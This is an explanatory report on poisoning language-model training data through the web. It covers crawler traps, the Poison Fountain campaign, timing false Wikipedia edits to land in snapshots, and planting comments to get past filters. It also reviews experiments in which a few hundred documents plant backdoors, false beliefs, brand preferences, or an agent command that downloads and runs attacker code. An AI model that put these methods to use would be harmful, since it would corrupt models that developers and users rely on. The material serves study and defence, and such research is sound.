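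These traps probably put little text into Common Crawl. Their owners mainly want to catch crawlers that ignore robots.txt, and CCBot obeys it, so it will never request a trap listed in that file. If the trap isn't listed, its pages count towards the site's page limit, so CCBot eventually stops, but the nonsense may take the place of the site's real pages.

Pages that contain little besides links leave almost no text after extraction. Markov text could get further through filtering than random characters do. Its pairs of neighbouring words come from real text, so a fastText classifier, which uses no sequences longer than a pair, would probably score it about as highly as the text it imitates. A larger model that processes whole passages would be more likely to recognise it as nonsense.

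### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a 2026 campaign, openly aims to damage models. The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* reports that people in the AI industry started it, and that the article's anonymous source works for a large US technology company. The organisers ask website operators to add links that deliver poisoned data to AI crawlers. According to Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, the campaign also encourages visitors to store and pass on the data. The organisers believe AI is already too widespread for regulation to work.

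Much of the data is computer code that looks correct but has small errors, according to AI Minor News Flash's *Feed the AI Some Poison!* (2026). The campaign's supporters want to supply a terabyte of poisoned data a day to AI crawlers by the end of 2026. At 190 kilobytes a page, the average in Common Crawl, that would be about 158 million pages a month. Getting that many pages into one crawl would take at least 158,000 new domains under the 2022 limits, though established sites could supply more pages each. A terabyte offered to crawlers would also probably yield much less than a terabyte of training text, especially if many sites pass on the same files.

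The filters used on general web text, such as the rules about curly brackets and end punctuation, also tend to remove code. Faulty code is more likely to get into the training data of a developer who collects code separately, unless the developer runs it to see whether it works.

The Register reports that an Anthropic study published in October 2025 inspired the campaign. The study found that a few hundred documents could poison even the largest models (Nolan, 2025, *A small amount of bad data can 'poison' even the largest AI*). But the study tested a backdoor, whereas Poison Fountain is meant to make models worse in general, so its text has to counteract the rest of the corpus.

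Nobody appears to have shown that Nepenthes, AI Labyrinth or Poison Fountain has changed a trained model. A United Nations University overview of crawler traps lists disruption of AI training among their strengths and mentions possible model collapse, but these are effects the traps might have. A company could test for an effect by training models with and without the junk, but it would have little reason to tell protesters if it found one.

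### Ordinary machine-written text

The crawl already contains a great deal of machine-written text that nobody planted to influence a model. To measure how much, Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) sampled 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl archives between January 2021 and July 2026. A detector scored each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated), and the study counted pages that scored at least 0.2. The count therefore includes pages that a person wrote and a chatbot edited.

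In the July 2026 sample, 10 percent of pages showed signs of AI authorship. About 41 percent of the 2.14 billion pages in that crawl are in English. If 10 percent of those English pages also show signs of AI authorship, that is roughly 88 million pages, well over a hundred times the 650,000 that 10,000 average domains would supply.

Old pages lower the overall share. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 35 percent showed signs of AI authorship. This figure is less certain, because only 10 to 15 percent of pages in a sample have a publication date in their HTML, and those pages may not be typical. Pew Research Center notes that another 2026 study, using Internet Archive data, also found 35 percent for newly published websites.

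The detector misclassifies some pages. It flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, most of them probably by mistake, so false alarms alone can't explain the rise to 10 percent. Pew also checked 62,370 pages with a commercial detector from the same company. The two detectors gave the same result for 96 percent of them, but they would match on about 90 percent by chance because both classify most pages as human-written.

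By early 2026, the share of pages showing signs of AI authorship had grown to about 9 percent on .com domains, compared with 4.6 percent on .org and around 1 percent on .edu and .gov. Anyone can register a .com domain, so a manipulator's new sites will probably be on .com, where machine-written text is most common.

This makes a manipulator's chatbot-written pages somewhat harder to identify. A few years ago, a developer who found thousands of chatbot-written pages might have suspected a campaign, but now most such pages are probably ordinary marketing, articles and product descriptions. A developer could remove every page that a detector flags, but that would discard about a tenth of the English pages, including many that people wrote themselves and only had a chatbot polish. It would also miss false claims written without a chatbot.

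## Manipulation through other people's sites

A manipulator who posts on someone else's site doesn't have to build up a new domain's rank or wait for a crawler to discover it. CCBot may already visit the page, and the text around the planted passage may be good enough to get it past the filters. But the site's owner or moderators can delete the passage. Researchers have estimated the chances of success on Wikipedia, where volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, and in the comment sections of ordinary web pages.

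### Frontrunning on Wikipedia

Wikipedia regularly publishes a snapshot of all its articles, and developers who want its text usually download that instead of crawling the live site. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that if someone inserts a false sentence just before the snapshot software copies an article, the sentence stays in that snapshot even if an editor deletes it from the site ten minutes later. They call this attack frontrunning.

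The manipulator has to know when the software will copy the article. At the time of the study, snapshots of the English Wikipedia started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. The software went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so if it copied an article nine hours into one snapshot, it would probably copy it about nine hours into the next. Wikipedia doesn't publish the time for each article, but its edit history shows which edits got into a snapshot and which came too late. The researchers used this to work out when the software had copied each article, to within 27 minutes on average. Most of their predictions for the next snapshot were right to within about half an hour.

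They also had to estimate how long a false edit would last. They went through 18 months of edits, identified those that undid earlier ones, and measured the time between the two. About 32 percent of these reversions took more than an hour. An edit made too early may be gone before the software arrives, and one made too late misses the snapshot. For a given safety margin, the share of edits that succeed is at least

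the average over all articles of *e*ᵢ × (1 − *r*ᵢ)

where *e*ᵢ is 1 if the edit to article *i* certainly came before the snapshot and 0 if it may have come too late, and *r*ᵢ is the probability that someone reverted it before the latest time at which the software could have copied the article. With the best margin, the result was 6.5 percent. It is so far below 32 percent partly because the researchers assumed the worse case for the manipulator whenever they were unsure of an article's copying time.

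The estimate may also be too low because it uses only edits that somebody noticed and undid. A plausible false date that nobody notices will be in every later snapshot. On the other hand, Carlini and colleagues made no edits of their own, for ethical reasons, and did not allow for Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing or its bans on vandals. They expect these measures would keep a manipulator from altering 6.5 percent of the encyclopedia.

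The figure is more useful as the chance that a single well-timed edit succeeds. At that rate, getting false text into 250 articles would take about 3,850 edits. They would all have to fall around the same snapshot, since a developer normally uses only one, and editors would probably notice that much vandalism at once. A manipulator with a single target has a better chance, because they can repeat the edit if someone reverts it too soon.

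Wikipedias in other languages are often easier to frontrun. Of the 35 the researchers examined, 22 had a higher success rate than the English one. The rates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, which makes the copying times easier to predict. Developers of multilingual models also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, because they have less text from other sources in these languages.

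Wikipedia could reduce this weakness fairly easily by copying articles in random order, or by holding each snapshot back for a day and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. According to the researchers, about half of reversions on the English Wikipedia happen within five minutes and 90 percent within a day. They reported the problem to Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, which acknowledged it.

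Developers can also do some of this themselves, because Wikipedia publishes snapshots that contain every past version of each article. *WPTokens* (2026) describes a research dataset built from one such snapshot of the French Wikipedia, dated 1 April 2026. The software used to build it counts a new version as a reversion if it is identical to one of the previous 15, and leaves out both the reversion and the edits it undid. This alone would not catch a frontrun edit, because the correction comes after the snapshot. But a developer could take each article as it stood a week before the snapshot and remove any edits that editors reverted during that week.

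### From a comment to a corpus

Wikipedia makes up a very small part of most corpora and has no article about most products or private individuals, while comments can be posted on a much wider range of pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a comment planted on an ordinary web page would end up in training data. Computational propaganda usually means using automated accounts to push a message at human readers, but here the message is intended for crawlers.

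The researchers call their method HalfLife. It calculates the inclusion probability of planted text as a product of three probabilities:

*P*(included) = *P*(injectable) × *P*(captured | injectable) × *P*(not filtered | captured and injectable)

A page is injectable if an outsider can put text on it. The planted text is captured if it remains after a program extracts the page's text from the HTML. The vertical bar means "given that", so the second probability covers only injectable pages, and the third only those where extraction kept the planted text. The manipulator controls none of these probabilities directly. Site owners decide who may comment, Common Crawl and the developer determine how the text is collected and extracted, and the developer chooses the filters.

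To estimate the first probability, the researchers searched 181,857 pages from the December 2025 crawl for signs of comment software and found comments on 3.4 percent. They replaced existing comments with planted ones in their own copies of the pages, because posting on the live sites could have harmed the owners and readers. Each planted comment was a question and answer, averaging 37.5 words in total. They then ran the pages through Resiliparse, the extractor used for Dolma 3, which kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments.

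Finally, they put the extracted text through Dolma 3's filters. The table shows what would remain if a manipulator tried to comment on a million randomly chosen pages from the crawl.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes the rules about form | 28.8% | 7,000 |
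| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The three filters together pass 5.5 percent of the pages that reach them, and the inclusion probability is about 0.13 percent. The paper's introduction gives 0.15 percent, but the figures it reports for each stage multiply to 0.13 percent. A filter that removes duplicate documents made no difference in this test. Dolma 3's separate search for repeated passages would normally have left comments this short in place.

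To get *n* documents into the corpus, a manipulator has to try *n*/*p* pages, where *p* is the inclusion probability. For 250 documents, this comes to

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 attempts

Graf and colleagues chose 250 documents because another study had planted a backdoor with that many. They consider posting this many feasible with automation, though changing a belief may take far more.

The number of comments is much smaller than the number of attempts, because 96.6 percent of the pages have no comments. A manipulator who could recognise suitable pages in advance would need only about 6,300 comments, which is 250 divided by the extraction and filtering rates (0.719 × 0.055). Common Crawl collected 2.10 billion pages in June 2026. If 3.4 percent of them had comments, there were about 71 million such pages.

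### Why better wording doesn't help

Most of the pages that failed the filters would have failed without a planted comment. When the researchers left the original comments in place, 7.2 percent of the pages passed, compared with 5.5 percent when they used planted ones. They call this difference insignificant, but it is a drop of about a quarter, so the planted comments may have caused some pages to fail.

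Rewording the comments over successive rounds did not significantly raise the share that got through the pipeline. The researchers had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write comments that made false claims about science or history, defamed public figures, or misstated who had made a language model. They ran each comment through the whole pipeline on a simulated page, told the model whether the comment had got through, and asked for a better version.

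One of the comments claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. The page containing it passed with a quality score of about 0.003, when the threshold for pages on its topic was about 0.00001. The score is an average over the whole page, so a single comment, whether silly or well written, has little effect on whether the page passes.

This suggests that a manipulator would gain more by choosing pages carefully than by polishing the text. About 60 percent of the pages that passed the rules about form then failed the English filter. If English pages pass the other steps at the same rate as other pages, a manipulator who commented only on English pages would need about 75,000 attempts instead of 190,000. Graf and colleagues note that developers of open corpora publish their sources and filtering tools, which could help a manipulator choose targets. They didn't measure how much this would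 help.

Some of these advantages are smaller for a manipulator who works in a language other than English. Dolma 3's pipeline discards pages that aren't in English, so the 0.13 percent figure is weak evidence about multilingual corpora. A language with few web pages offers fewer places to comment, but each comment that reaches the corpus makes up a larger share of the text in that language.

### Advertisements

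Advertising networks also let outsiders put content on pages they don't own, often without the site owner approving each advertisement. An advertiser can reach a huge number of pages this way, which might make the first probability in the formula seem high, but the route fails completely at the second step. Graf and colleagues found this when they looked at more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages from the same crawl.

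The advertising network doesn't choose an advertisement until a script runs in the visitor's browser, and CCBot doesn't run scripts. As a result, 92.9 percent of the slots were empty placeholders. Another 0.15 percent were image banners without text, and the researchers could not classify 6.9 percent. They found no text advertisements.

Some developers' crawlers run scripts, so the researchers revisited 10,000 of the pages with software that behaves like a browser. Most slots now contained an advertisement, but 76 percent of all slots were frames loaded from another site. Browsers keep such a frame's content separate from the surrounding page, so a program that extracts the page's text doesn't get the advertisement. About 5.6 percent of the slots added text to the page. The researchers checked this text by hand and found that none of it came from an advertiser. Two thirds was automatic links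 from Google suggesting topics, and the rest was stray script code.

The test covered only advertisements that networks place automatically, not sponsored articles or affiliate links. A site publishes a sponsored article as part of its own content, in ordinary HTML text, so CCBot would collect it like any other article. However, the site's owner has to agree to publish it, which makes it hard to place thousands of them.

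### What rewriting preserves

Graf and colleagues also tested which planted text survives when a language model rewrites pages before training. They took pages that had already passed all the filters, planted four types of text in them, and split them into passages of up to 225 words. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each passage in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Pages | Preserved after rewriting |
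|---|---|---|
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |
| A trigger followed by a harmful answer | 300 | 6.7% (trigger only) |
| A trigger followed by gibberish | 257 | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repetition of the question | 310 | 1.0% |

Harmful answers survived rewriting about as well as claims did, with 70 percent still recognisable. But the model dropped the trigger from most of the pages. The trigger was a random string of letters, which a model can hardly be expected to paraphrase. Without the trigger, a harmful answer is no longer part of a backdoor, although it is still harmful text in the corpus.

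If a developer trained only on rewritten text, a manipulator would need about 290,000 attempts to get 250 belief claims into the corpus, compared with 190,000 without rewriting. For gibberish, the number would rise to almost 16 million. This assumes that gibberish passes the earlier filters as often as the fluent comments in the main test, so the real number is probably higher. But developers often use rewritten pages alongside the originals, so the planted text may still be in the corpus in its original form.

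The 65.3 percent figure is for claims that one carmaker is better than another. These are largely matters of opinion, so the rewriting model had little to correct. The model was also told only to paraphrase, and a developer who asked for a summary or a set of exam questions would get different results.

### What the simulation leaves out

The 0.13 percent figure holds only if every comment is published and is still on the page when the crawler arrives. The researchers confirmed that comments could be posted, but only on their own copy of WordPress, the most common website software in their sample, which they had set up to accept anonymous comments. Real sites may use spam filters or hold comments for approval, and neither is visible in a page's HTML. If only one comment in ten got through, the number of attempts needed would rise tenfold, to 1.9 million.

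CCBot also has to revisit the page after the comment is posted. The test used pages that were already in the archive, whereas a real comment appears only in later captures. The crawler gives low priority to old articles that rarely change, so it may not capture the comment for months, though each crawl is another chance as long as the comment stays up.

Many sites also accept comments only from registered users. In the paper's breakdown of comment software, 84,429 of 372,883 pages, or 23 percent, allowed posting without an account. Applying this share to the main estimate gives the following (the calculation is not in the paper):

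0.13% × 0.23 ≈ 0.03%

250 / 0.0003 ≈ 820,000 attempts, using unrounded figures

The manipulator still has to publish about 6,300 comments, but has to look through more pages to find places for them. Registration requirements don't always prevent this, since many sites let anyone open an account.

This correction is uncertain because the breakdown by software comes from a different sample, covering 100 of the crawl's archive files, that is inconsistent with the 3.4 percent. A monthly crawl has 100,000 such files and between 2 and 2.6 billion pages, so 100 complete files would contain 2 to 2.6 million pages. Of these, 14 to 19 percent would have comment software, and 3 to 4 percent would accept comments without an account. The original estimate would then be about right even for manipulators without accounts. The two samples may differ because the breakdown includes pages where the software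 is present but nobody has commented. For now, 0.03 percent is a cautious estimate of the inclusion probability and 0.13 percent a more generous one, and both assume that no moderator intervenes.

### Other pipelines

Graf and colleagues tested only one pipeline, and another could give a very different result. The choice of extractor alone affects which pages remain and whether readers' comments stay in the text. To avoid this kind of poisoning, a developer could remove all comments during extraction.

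*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested filters more broadly, running the output of Poison Fountain and two crawler traps, one of them Nepenthes, through reproductions of four public pipelines. Of the code that Poison Fountain supplied, 66.5 percent contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, but 93.6 percent of it passed a pipeline for code, compared with 95.0 percent of ordinary code from GitHub.

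The traps' text did much worse at first, with only 16.4 percent getting through. When the researchers added a full stop to the end of each paragraph, the share rose to 91.9 percent, although the text made no more sense than before. This supports the view that the filters respond to a text's form, not its correctness. The increase also shows how strongly a survival rate can depend on a single rule, so the 5.5 percent measured with Dolma 3's filters is not a reliable estimate for other corpora.

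Zhang and colleagues also found real examples in the archive, which the comment study did not. They identified 564 different documents in Common Crawl from three addresses where people had said on Reddit that they were running such tools. One Nepenthes page, collected in early 2025, had reached FineWeb. These examples show that deliberately bad text can get from a live website into a published corpus, but not how often a planted comment would get past someone else's moderation, because the servers' owners chose to publish the material.

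### The comparison with Wikipedia

Graf and colleagues argue that 0.13 percent is a lot because Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3. But the 0.13 percent is a share of the pages crawled, while Wikipedia's figure is a share of the finished corpus. The filters discard most crawled pages, so each page that gets through makes up a larger share of the corpus than it did of the crawl. Correcting for this would make the comments look more important.

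The bigger problem is that the comparison assumes a manipulator tries every page in the crawl. Dolma 3 has about 3.15 billion web pages, and 0.067 percent of that is 2.1 million. To get that many documents into the corpus, a manipulator would have to make about 1.6 billion attempts and publish about 54 million comments. The 250 documents in the smaller campaign would be about one in every 12.6 million pages.

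A Wikipedia article and a page with a planted comment also differ in how much planted text they contain. In the comment study, only 37.5 words on the page come from the manipulator, and the model learns the rest of the page as well. Developers may repeat Wikipedia during training, as OpenAI did for GPT-3. Comments give a manipulator far more places to post and much less moderation, but a false sentence that stays in a Wikipedia snapshot may have more influence than the same sentence under a blog post.

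## How much planted text it takes to change a model

Planted text may get into a training corpus and still be too little to affect the model. Researchers measure how much is needed by training models from scratch on text they have poisoned themselves. They skip the crawler and the filters, so their results apply only to planted text that has already got past both.

Some researchers measure planted text as a share of all training tokens, and others count documents. For commercial models, the two measures can give very different estimates of how much text an attacker needs. Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1 on 30 trillion tokens, and 0.001 percent of that is 300 million tokens, or about 250,000 blog posts of 900 words. If a few hundred documents were enough at any scale, one person with a few websites could supply them.

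### One token in a thousand

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from the first Dolma corpus. Poisoned documents made up 0.1 percent of the tokens and imitated conversations between a user and an assistant. The researchers then turned the models into assistants by training them on clean data, first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on pairs of answers, from which a model learns to prefer the better one (direct preference optimisation).

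They planted four kinds of behaviour, each in separate models.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Persisted, for up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeat the prompt, including any confidential instructions | Yes | Persisted |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |
| Prefer one product or assert a false fact | No | Persisted |

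The third backdoor often made the model produce incoherent text when a harmful request contained the trigger, but it did not make the model give harmful answers more often than a clean model. The researchers suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complex pattern.

To test whether planted text could change a model's beliefs, the researchers chose 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts. One planted claim was that California is larger than Texas. They then checked whether a model gave a higher probability to a prepared answer favouring the planted side than to one favouring the other side. The poisoned models did this for more pairs than the clean models did, even after post-training. All 100 pairs shared the planted 0.1 percent of the corpus, so if the researchers divided it evenly, each pair had about a million tokens, or 0.001 percent of the corpus.

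They tried smaller amounts of planted text only with the gibberish backdoor. It worked about as well at 0.01 percent as at 0.1 percent, and it still clearly survived post-training at 0.001 percent.

Zhang and colleagues considered 0.1 percent a practical dose because a manipulator could reach it through Wikipedia alone. Wikipedia made up 4.3 percent of the data used for the Allen Institute's early OLMo models, and Carlini and colleagues had estimated that a manipulator could alter 6.5 percent of Wikipedia, which would be nearly 0.3 percent of the data. Wikipedia makes up a much smaller share of the documents in Dolma 3, so the same calculation gives about 0.004 percent.

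### 250 documents

All of these models were trained on the same amount of text, so it's unclear from the results whether the share or the number of poisoned documents mattered. Souly, Rando and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a fixed amount of computing. This came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, regardless of its size. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

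Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, more than these parts add up to, probably because the models' own tokenizer splits the random tokens into smaller pieces.

The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. To measure this, the researchers calculated the perplexity of the model's output:

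perplexity = exp(average of −log *p*)

where *p* is the probability of each token in view of the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2, and for random text it is far higher. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, it rose by more than 200 in models of every size. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

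The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's usual corpus and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. The backdoor was about equally strong in both models. It should have been much weaker in the largest model if its strength depended on the share of planted text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1 and 5 percent, and success again depended on how many the model had seen. Teaching the model the backdoor took more examples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of texts a model processes between adjustments to its parameters. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. Further training on clean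 text gradually weakened the backdoor.

They did not test whether either backdoor survives post-training.

### Backdoors in agents

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did test this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, with a more dangerous behaviour. They planted a command to download and run a program from an address the attacker controls. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a user's computer. After the two kinds of post-training that Zhang and colleagues had used, they added reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards correct results.

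The researchers compared two kinds of poisoned documents. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant gave the command. Others looked like ordinary technical text, such as a forum answer or a software changelog, and stated that the trigger calls for the command. They also compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on some companies' computers. The table shows how often the attack on the largest model succeeded after all post-training, with 0.1 percent of the tokens poisoned.

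| Trigger | Poison written as statements | Poison written as conversations |
|---|---|---|
| File path | 92.7% | 3.2% |
| Rare string | 10.5% | 0.0% |

In these figures, a prompt counts as a success if the agent gave the command at least once in 32 attempts. On a single attempt, the statements worked 50.9 percent of the time with the file path and 1.8 percent with the rare string. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never gave the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

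Hu and colleagues think that planted conversations teach a model a way of responding, which clean post-training can overwrite, whereas planted statements teach it a supposed fact, which post-training does not correct. If so, manipulators on the web have an advantage, because the statements with this more lasting effect can be written as ordinary prose, which is also harder to filter out than imitation chat logs.

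The larger models were more vulnerable. With statements and the file path, the success rate averaged 13.1 percent in the smallest model, 51.9 percent in the middle one and 92.7 percent in the largest. But results varied widely between runs. Three versions of the middle model, trained the same way with different random settings, had success rates between 24 and 84 percent.

The attack was much weaker with fewer poisoned documents. By the researchers' figures, a poisoned document averaged about 200 tokens, so 0.1 percent of the corpus was roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model gave the command at least once for 1.4 percent of prompts. In five runs with 250 documents, which covered both triggers, neither the largest model nor the smaller ones ever gave the command.

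This shows that 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor, but it does not contradict the result of Souly and colleagues. The 250 documents here contained only about 50,000 tokens, an eighth as many as theirs, and the model had to learn an exact command instead of any gibberish and retain it through post-training.

### Indirect poisoning

A manipulator can also plant a response without ever showing it in the training text. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, chose a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens. They calculated how training on this pair would change a model's parameters and searched for other text that would change them in nearly the same direction. In symbols, they looked for a text that maximises

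cos(*g*ₛ, *g*ₚ)

where *g*ₛ and *g*ₚ are the directions of change that the secret and the planted text produce. The value is 1 if the two directions are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

The researchers trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 5 to 10 billion tokens. With less than 0.005 percent of the tokens poisoned, tokens from the secret response appeared among the models' most probable predictions far more often than expected by chance. For the largest model, the probability of this happening by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. This is overwhelming evidence that the model had trained on the planted text, but it doesn't show that the model would write out the secret response.

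The method is poorly suited to Common Crawl. The planted texts were gibberish, and a quality classifier rated all of them low quality. The attacker also has to train a similar model first and know the target's tokenizer. Bouaziz and colleagues designed the method mainly for dataset owners who want to prove that someone has used their data. They did not test whether it still works after post-training.

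### False claims and brand preferences

Less is known about how much text it takes to change the answers a model gives all users, because such changes are harder to measure than backdoors. In a 2025 experiment published in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues replaced part of a model's training data with false medical claims. According to a review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the false claims made up 0.001 percent of the data and raised harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 4.8 percent. The model's scores on standard language tests did not change, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

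Graf and colleagues, who estimated that a planted comment has a 0.13 percent chance of being included, also tested whether such comments change a model's answers about three pairs of competitors, Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers that favoured the first company, planted 40 of them and kept 20 for testing. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on filtered web pages from Dolma 3, using about 40 tokens per parameter. They then post-trained the models on clean example answers.

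The researchers then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the planted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. The table shows the increase in percentage points over a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | Before post-training, 0.001% poison | Before post-training, 0.1% poison | After post-training, 0.001% poison | After post-training, 0.1% poison |
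|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

With the largest amount of planted text, the largest model's preference for the planted company rose by 19.0 points, but only 2.6 points of that remained after post-training. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect. In the two largest models, planting a hundred times as much text made almost no difference after post-training. Each pair of companies had only 20 test questions, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance.

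The format of the poison mattered little before post-training. The researchers wrote it as an exchange between a user and an assistant, as a question and answer marked "Q" and "A", and without labels. At the highest dose, these formats raised the largest model's preference by 19.0, 19.3 and 18.2 points. After post-training, the increases were 2.6 and 2.2 points for the labelled formats, and the unlabelled one had no effect (−0.3). In the smallest model, the unlabelled format had the largest remaining increase after post-training, at 9.0 points. If even larger models behave like the largest one tested, unlabelled comments, which look the most natural on a web page, would be the least effective format for a manipulator after post-training.

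This trend may not continue. The agents became more vulnerable with size even after post-training, and for them ordinary prose worked better than imitation conversations. One possible reason for the difference is that clean post-training data contains no triggers, so it does little to change a backdoor, but it does contain many questions that resemble a request for advice on cars. Hu and colleagues also used more varied poison. They had a language model write a different document for each combination of topic and style, while Graf and colleagues reused 40 short texts. At the highest dose, the largest model would have been trained on each of these texts about 26,000 times, and it may have memorised the sentences without forming a general preference that could survive post-training. Zhang and colleagues also found that planted beliefs persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so size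 alone does not explain the loss of the preference.

### Number of documents or share of tokens

If *n* planted documents have an average length of *ℓ* tokens and the whole corpus has *D* tokens, the poisoned share is

*s* = *nℓ*/*D*

If an attack needs a fixed share of the corpus, *n* has to grow in proportion to the corpus. Souly and colleagues argue that it needs a fixed number instead, so *n* stays the same and the share shrinks as the corpus grows. They suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for the greater amount of clean text.

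The answer may depend on how much competing text the corpus contains. As a rough illustration, suppose a model's preference depended only on how much text supports each side:

preference for the planted side = *a*/(*a* + *b*)

where *a* is the amount of planted text and *b* the amount of text that supports the other side. For a unique trigger, *b* is zero, so more clean text changes nothing. For a common belief, *b* normally grows with the corpus. If a corpus of 50 billion tokens contains 1,000 passages in favour of Renault, one that is 100 times larger might contain 100,000, and a manipulator promoting Citroën would need 100 times as much planted text for the same effect. A claim about a new kettle that nobody else has reviewed would be closer to the backdoor.

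The brand experiment can be used to check this, although Graf and colleagues set the amount of planted text as a share of the training data. Their larger models were trained on more text, so a large model with a low share received about as many planted tokens as a small model with a share ten times higher. The table compares such pairs before post-training. The token counts are not in the paper but are calculated from the 40 training tokens per parameter.

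| Planted tokens | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| About 270,000 | 65 million parameters, 0.01%: +9.5 | 709 million parameters, 0.001%: +11.1 |
| About 560,000 | 150 million parameters, 0.01%: +16.0 | 1.3 billion parameters, 0.001%: +11.2 |
| About 2.7 million | 65 million parameters, 0.1%: +18.6 | 709 million parameters, 0.01%: +17.6 |
| About 5.6 million | 150 million parameters, 0.1%: +20.1 | 1.3 billion parameters, 0.01%: +18.7 |

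The increases are similar in three of the four rows despite the tenfold difference in share. When the share stayed at 0.001 percent, the increase grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. So before post-training, the number of planted tokens predicts the effect better than the share does, even for beliefs. The evidence is limited because the effect levels off at around 20 points, and the last two rows are close to that. The larger corpus may have diluted the effect somewhat in the second row. The pattern disappears after post-training, when the smaller models in the table kept 5.3 to 7.4 points and the larger ones only 1.5 to 3.3.

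The agent experiments leave unclear how much planted text a backdoor needs to survive post-training. Hu and colleagues put 50,000 documents containing the rare string in the training data of each of three models, and used more training data overall for the larger models. The attack succeeded for 0.6 percent of prompts in the smallest model, 20.8 percent in the middle one and 0.8 percent in the largest. They ran each test only once, so most of this variation may be due to chance.

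Nobody appears to have repeated the 250-document experiment at a larger scale. The 2026 studies of agents and brands used smaller models than Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 260 billion tokens. Microsoft's corpus is about 115 times that size. The number of planted documents needed could still be the same at that scale.

### Why 250 comments are not 250 documents

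Graf and colleagues based their figure of 190,000 attempts on the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. But those documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and a comment of 37.5 words has about 50. So 250 comments contain about 12,500 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the original experiment. Matching that would take 8,400 comments in the corpus, which would require about 6.5 million attempts.

Tokens may not be the right unit for measuring this. If changing a model mainly takes a certain number of separate adjustments, as Souly and colleagues suspect, many short comments could work better than a few long documents with the same total length. Each comment would still teach the model less than a long document. A poisoned document in their experiment had hundreds of random tokens after the trigger, all of which trained the model to produce gibberish, and a comment has room for a few dozen at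 most.

The 0.13 percent estimate is also for fluent comments, not gibberish, and the 250-document experiment did not test fluent claims about a brand.

### What a campaign of comments would need

A better starting point for a brand campaign is the lowest dose that Graf and colleagues tested. Their largest model read about 52 billion tokens, so 0.001 percent is

52 billion × 0.00001 = 520,000 tokens

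At 50 tokens each, this is 10,400 comments in the corpus. With an inclusion probability of 0.13 percent, the manipulator would have to try

10,400 / 0.0013 = 8 million pages

Most of those pages have no comments, so the manipulator would publish about 260,000 comments. In the experiment, this amount of planted text raised the model's preference for the planted company by 11.2 points before post-training and 2.3 points after it.

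Commercial models train on far more text. If beliefs require a fixed share, the effort grows in proportion:

| Training tokens | Planted tokens | Comments in the corpus | Comments published | Pages tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 billion | 520,000 | 10,400 | 260,000 | 8 million |
| 5 trillion | 50 million | 1 million | 25 million | 770 million |
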